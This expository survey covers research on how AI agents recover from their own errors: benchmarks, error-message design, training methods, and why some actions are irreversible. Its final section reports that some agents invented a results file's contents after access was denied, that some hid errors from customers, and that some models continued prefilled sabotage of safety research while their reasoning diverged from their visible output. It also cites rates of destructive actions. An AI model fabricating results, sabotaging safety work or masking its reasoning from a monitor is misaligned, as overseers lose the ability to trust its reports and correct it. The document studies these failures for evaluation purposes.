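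Larger models recover from errors better. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, ReInBench, from 1,259 existing runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors on OSWorld, a set of browser and desktop tasks, and from 32.8% of 201 errors on a separate set of web tasks. The web runs came from a different model and agent program, so the gap doesn't show that recovery is harder on websites.

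Three models attempted the OSWorld tasks. The table divides the dataset's error counts by its number of runs.

| Model | Errors per run | Share recovered | Errors left per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many errors unrepaired as its predecessor. If it had recovered at the older model's rate, it would have left 0.55 per run, so more of the improvement came from making fewer errors than from repairing more of them. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired, because it made fewer. None of these models is current, but the same calculation would show whether newer agents last longer because they avoid mistakes or because they undo them.

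Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld, though one took 78. In 172 of the 725 recoveries across both sets of tasks, the agent never visibly noticed its error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then pick the right product.

Agents completed 60.0% of runs when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Full recovery probably helps, but easy tasks make both recovery and completion more likely, so the difference overstates the benefit.

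Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports a much higher figure. The company, which sells training data, examined 1,805 runs by eight models, including Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Successful runs contained 2.09 errors per task, compared with 2.71 in failed runs, and the agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs. An agent can hardly pass the tests without dealing with the errors that matter, so the 95.0% isn't a recovery rate for agents in general. Many of the errors were also immediately obvious, such as a command that didn't exist.

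### Resuming from a failed run

Agents make different mistakes, so a fair comparison of how well they recover has to start them all from the same ones. Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, did this with command-line tasks in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It had the weak model gpt-4o-mini attempt the tasks, then had stronger models continue from the failed attempts. The stronger models scored 11.2% on average, compared with 26.3% from a clean start. The tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average, so this comparison may exaggerate how much the earlier mistakes lowered the scores.

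The rankings also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but ranked third in recovery, where GPT-5 came first despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. Letta also varied what the new agent received. Agents did best with only the altered files, worse when they also got a summary of the failed attempt, and worst when they got the full record of actions. This fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which errors in a model's record make further errors more likely.

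Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, tested three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, on 12 failed states from a benchmark of this kind. The agent could retry, verify its result or hand over to a replacement. Success rates were between 1.4% and 8.3%, but they are a poor measure of skill at recovery, because in 487 of the 864 attempts the model didn't follow the required format and the attempt never reached the program that checks results.

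The study's main point is that a benchmark can look reliable even when no agent has recovered. Researchers often check whether repeated runs favor the same recovery action. For one model, the runs agreed 85.4% of the time, but only because every action failed in both runs and so tied for best.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of how well agents recover. The researchers took 129 errors from runs by ten open-weight models and restored the exact state after each one. Most of these errors are silent. For instance, the software reports success when an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models then continued from these states with four levels of help. *Complete recovery* means correcting the error, finishing the task and leaving other data intact. In tasks with a customer, the agent must also follow company rules, make no false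 claims and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, was far ahead of the others, although it skipped the 54 errors in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. Most models didn't correct the error even when the researchers told them where it was, so noticing it was not the only obstacle. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%.

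Passing a task's tests didn't reliably show that an agent had fixed its error. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the tests still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. On the BFCL tasks, agents corrected the error with the help of a plan in 84 runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

GPT-6.1-sol's 16% is well below the 55% that older models achieved in ReInBench, but the two tests differ in almost every way. *SecondChance* sets a stricter standard, and its errors are harder to see. The researchers knew of a fix for only 57 of the 129 errors and had proved that 15 could not be fixed. Among the fixable errors outside AppWorld, the best model recovered completely from 54% with a plan. Most models also had to continue a record written by another model, and Moonshot AI warns that this alone can make Kimi K3 unstable. So we can't conclude that a leading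 agent would recover from only 16% of its own silent errors.

### How the error message arrives

Other researchers inject errors so that they can control what the agent sees. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same error message presented in different ways. In these tests, the right response to a temporary failure was to repeat the call. When the message stayed in the tool's output, where agents normally find it, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call at most 37% of the time. When the software restated the failure in the user's message, the same five almost always repeated it. Moving the error message therefore puts a language model in a different state, even though the facts and the correct action are the same.

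The best place to put a note about an error depended on the model and the error. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped after 95% of errors that it couldn't fix, such as being denied access. That fell to 2% when the software deleted the failed call and put a note about it in the user's message, but rose to 100% when the software kept the call and added the note as a new user message. In both cases the note also included advice on what to do, so these figures measure how well a model follows advice, not how well it diagnoses an error.

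Woo and colleagues then built this second arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software recognized the type of error and gave the right advice in only 29.8% of cases, so better detection might help more. On Loud/Quiet, which has longer tasks with both visible and silent errors, it made no measurable difference.

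### What training on recoveries adds

Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, trains an agent by reinforcement learning on recoveries from its own mistakes:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times.
2. Software looks for points where attempts with the same history split and ended differently, and for points where the agent went around in a loop.
3. A stronger model reads these passages and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
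4. Software restores the environment to its state after the questionable steps, adds the hint, and lets the agent continue.
5. Training favors the new actions if the task ends with a higher reward than before. The hint is missing from the agent's input during this update, so the agent learns to change course without one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the two tool tests from 39.6% to 41.3%. It reduced the number of errors but left the recovery rates almost unchanged, as we might expect if training pushes the agent harder to avoid mistakes than to repair them. ReflectPO raised the score to 45.4%. With it, the agent repaired a share of its errors 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but still left roughly four out of five unrepaired.

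About half of the extra gain in the score came from assigning credit to individual steps more precisely, which Li and Cai also tested without the recovery attempts. The recoveries themselves added about two points. This is a modest gain for a method that needs a stronger model and an environment that software can rewind, though we can't infer from the result for one small model how much larger agents would gain.

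### Where corrections are hard to give

If an action is irreversible, the task's recoverability, u, can be as large as the value of the whole task, and DAgger loses its advantage over plain cloning. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs to find out when errors became impossible to fix. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the error became impossible to fix as soon as the agent made it. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. In the nine cases, a label for the state after the mistake could teach the agent little more than to report the damage. The useful label is the one for the state before the mistake, where the expert would have chosen a different action or asked the user.

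Some irreversible mistakes happen because the agent can't tell what state it is in. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulates services that carry out a request, such as charging a customer, but never confirm it. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the service had done nothing. Two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters completed 83.5% of tasks without this fault. With the fault, they completed 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. When software simply repeated failed requests, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Two commercial models showed the same gap between normal and faulty conditions.

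The label "try again" is therefore right after some timeouts and wrong after others that look identical. However many such labels an agent trains on, it will not learn to tell these timeouts apart. An expert would have to label the state "check whether the charge went through", which works only if the agent has a way to check. Engineers can also change the environment by adding an *idempotency key*, a code that lets a service recognize a repeated request. With these keys, agents succeeded in every trial on the three operations whose services supported them. Woo and colleagues likewise warn that software should advise an agent to retry only when repeating the action is safe.

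**Environments that nobody can reset** are a problem mainly for reinforcement learning. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and ReflectPO also has to return to a state partway through an attempt. In a company's live database, or in a negotiation with a real customer, the first attempt changes the starting conditions for the second. With only one attempt from each starting point, GRPO has no group average to compare it with. DAgger needs new runs on similar tasks but never has to return to the same state. The learner still needs somewhere to make its mistakes, though, and for a live system that usually means a simulator. An agent trained on simulated customers learns recoveries that work on them, but a real person whom it has charged twice may react differently.

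Delay also undermines reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards arriving while the attempts still resemble what the current policy would do. DAgger's kart controller needed 15 rounds of training before it stopped falling off the track. If the result of each attempt took 90 days to arrive, 15 rounds would take 3.7 years. GLM-5's developers already discard attempts by versions of the model that are too far behind the current one, and with a 90-day delay they could have to discard every attempt.

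DAgger doesn't have to wait for the outcome, because an expert can label actions immediately. But the expert has to know the right action in advance, and even good experts often don't when choosing a crop or designing a clinical trial. Developers can instead reward an early sign of success, such as the first week's sales. The agent will then learn to fix the problems that lower that number, which may not be the problems that ruin the final result.

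Covariate shift returns when a task is longer than any training episode. If the longest episode has 1,000 steps, an agent on a 5,000-step task spends most of its time with a longer history than any it trained on. It may also discover a mistake thousands of steps after making it, a longer delay than any training episode could contain. The agent would have to rely on recovery skills learned on shorter tasks, and there is little evidence that these carry over.

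The closest test in ReInBench measures recovery within a single run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. The 76.0% may also be high because an error that an agent has already recovered from is likely to be of an easy type. The 47.5% is slightly below the average for the whole dataset, 51.7%, so there is no sign that agents get better at recovery in general with practice.

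ReflectPO offers a more encouraging hint. It limited training attempts to about 24,600 tokens of output, yet of the four categories in BFCL, Qwen3-8B improved most in the long-context one, from 36.5% to 45.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that score by a point. But a longer context doesn't necessarily give an agent more steps in which to make mistakes, and neither study trained agents on short tasks and then tested their recovery on much longer ones.

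Finally, **the learner may already be as good as any available expert**. DAgger's guarantee limits how far the learner falls short of its expert, so it doesn't ensure that the learner can recover from errors when the expert can't. In *SecondChance*, 12 of the 57 errors that had a known fix were never corrected by any model in any condition. None of those models could have shown the others how to fix these 12, though the researchers' repair scripts could have.

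Reinforcement learning needs no expert if a program can check the result, but the agent has to succeed sometimes. ReflectPO partly avoids the need for an expert, because its stronger model doesn't have to solve the task. That model compares two of the agent's attempts and gives a hint, and the final reward shows whether the hint helped. This works only if some attempts go better than others. If nobody can solve the task or check the answer, neither labels nor rewards are available.

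### Departures from intended conduct

An agent can also go wrong by deceiving a user or doing something its developer has forbidden. Tests can detect a broken program, but detecting misconduct usually requires a judge. Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused access. With ordinary error messages, two Qwen3 models still wrote a results file in 33% and 50% of runs, and they must have invented its contents. A test that checked only whether the file existed would have rewarded this. When the software restated the error and told the agent to report it, the agent did so in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

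Judges can be people or other models. In *SecondChance*, a language model with fixed instructions decided whether an agent had made false claims or hidden its error. Two researchers agreed with it on all 60 answers they checked, but those answers came from only ten cases. Judging is harder when the agent's visible work looks innocent. If the judge misses such a case, it gives the wrong label, and training reinforces the behavior it was meant to correct.

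Safety training has also lacked examples of recovering from mistakes. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that it acted mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Models had learned to begin with a refusal, but if a harmful answer was already under way, they tended to continue it. The researchers added examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which extended the models' safe behavior deeper into the reply. Like expert corrections, these examples train the model to take the right action from a state that a good demonstration would never contain.

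Developers now test for this with a *prefill*, text that testers write as if the model had produced it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly easier to lead astray with prefills than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it behaved better on most other measures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes improvement on tests closer to an agent's work. On a test of destructive actions in live systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Mythos Preview was also less destructive than Opus 4.6 when testers restarted it from partly completed coding sessions.

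UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave four Claude models records in which an agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. None of the models started sabotage unprompted, but when given these records, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview version of Opus 4.7 in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning didn't match its visible output, so a judge who read only the output could have missed the sabotage.

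These tests have the same weakness as benchmarks that give one model's failed run to another: the model may recognize that it didn't write the record. UK AISI calls this recognition "prefill awareness" and measures it separately. A model that abandons sabotage it attributes to someone else might still continue sabotage it started itself.
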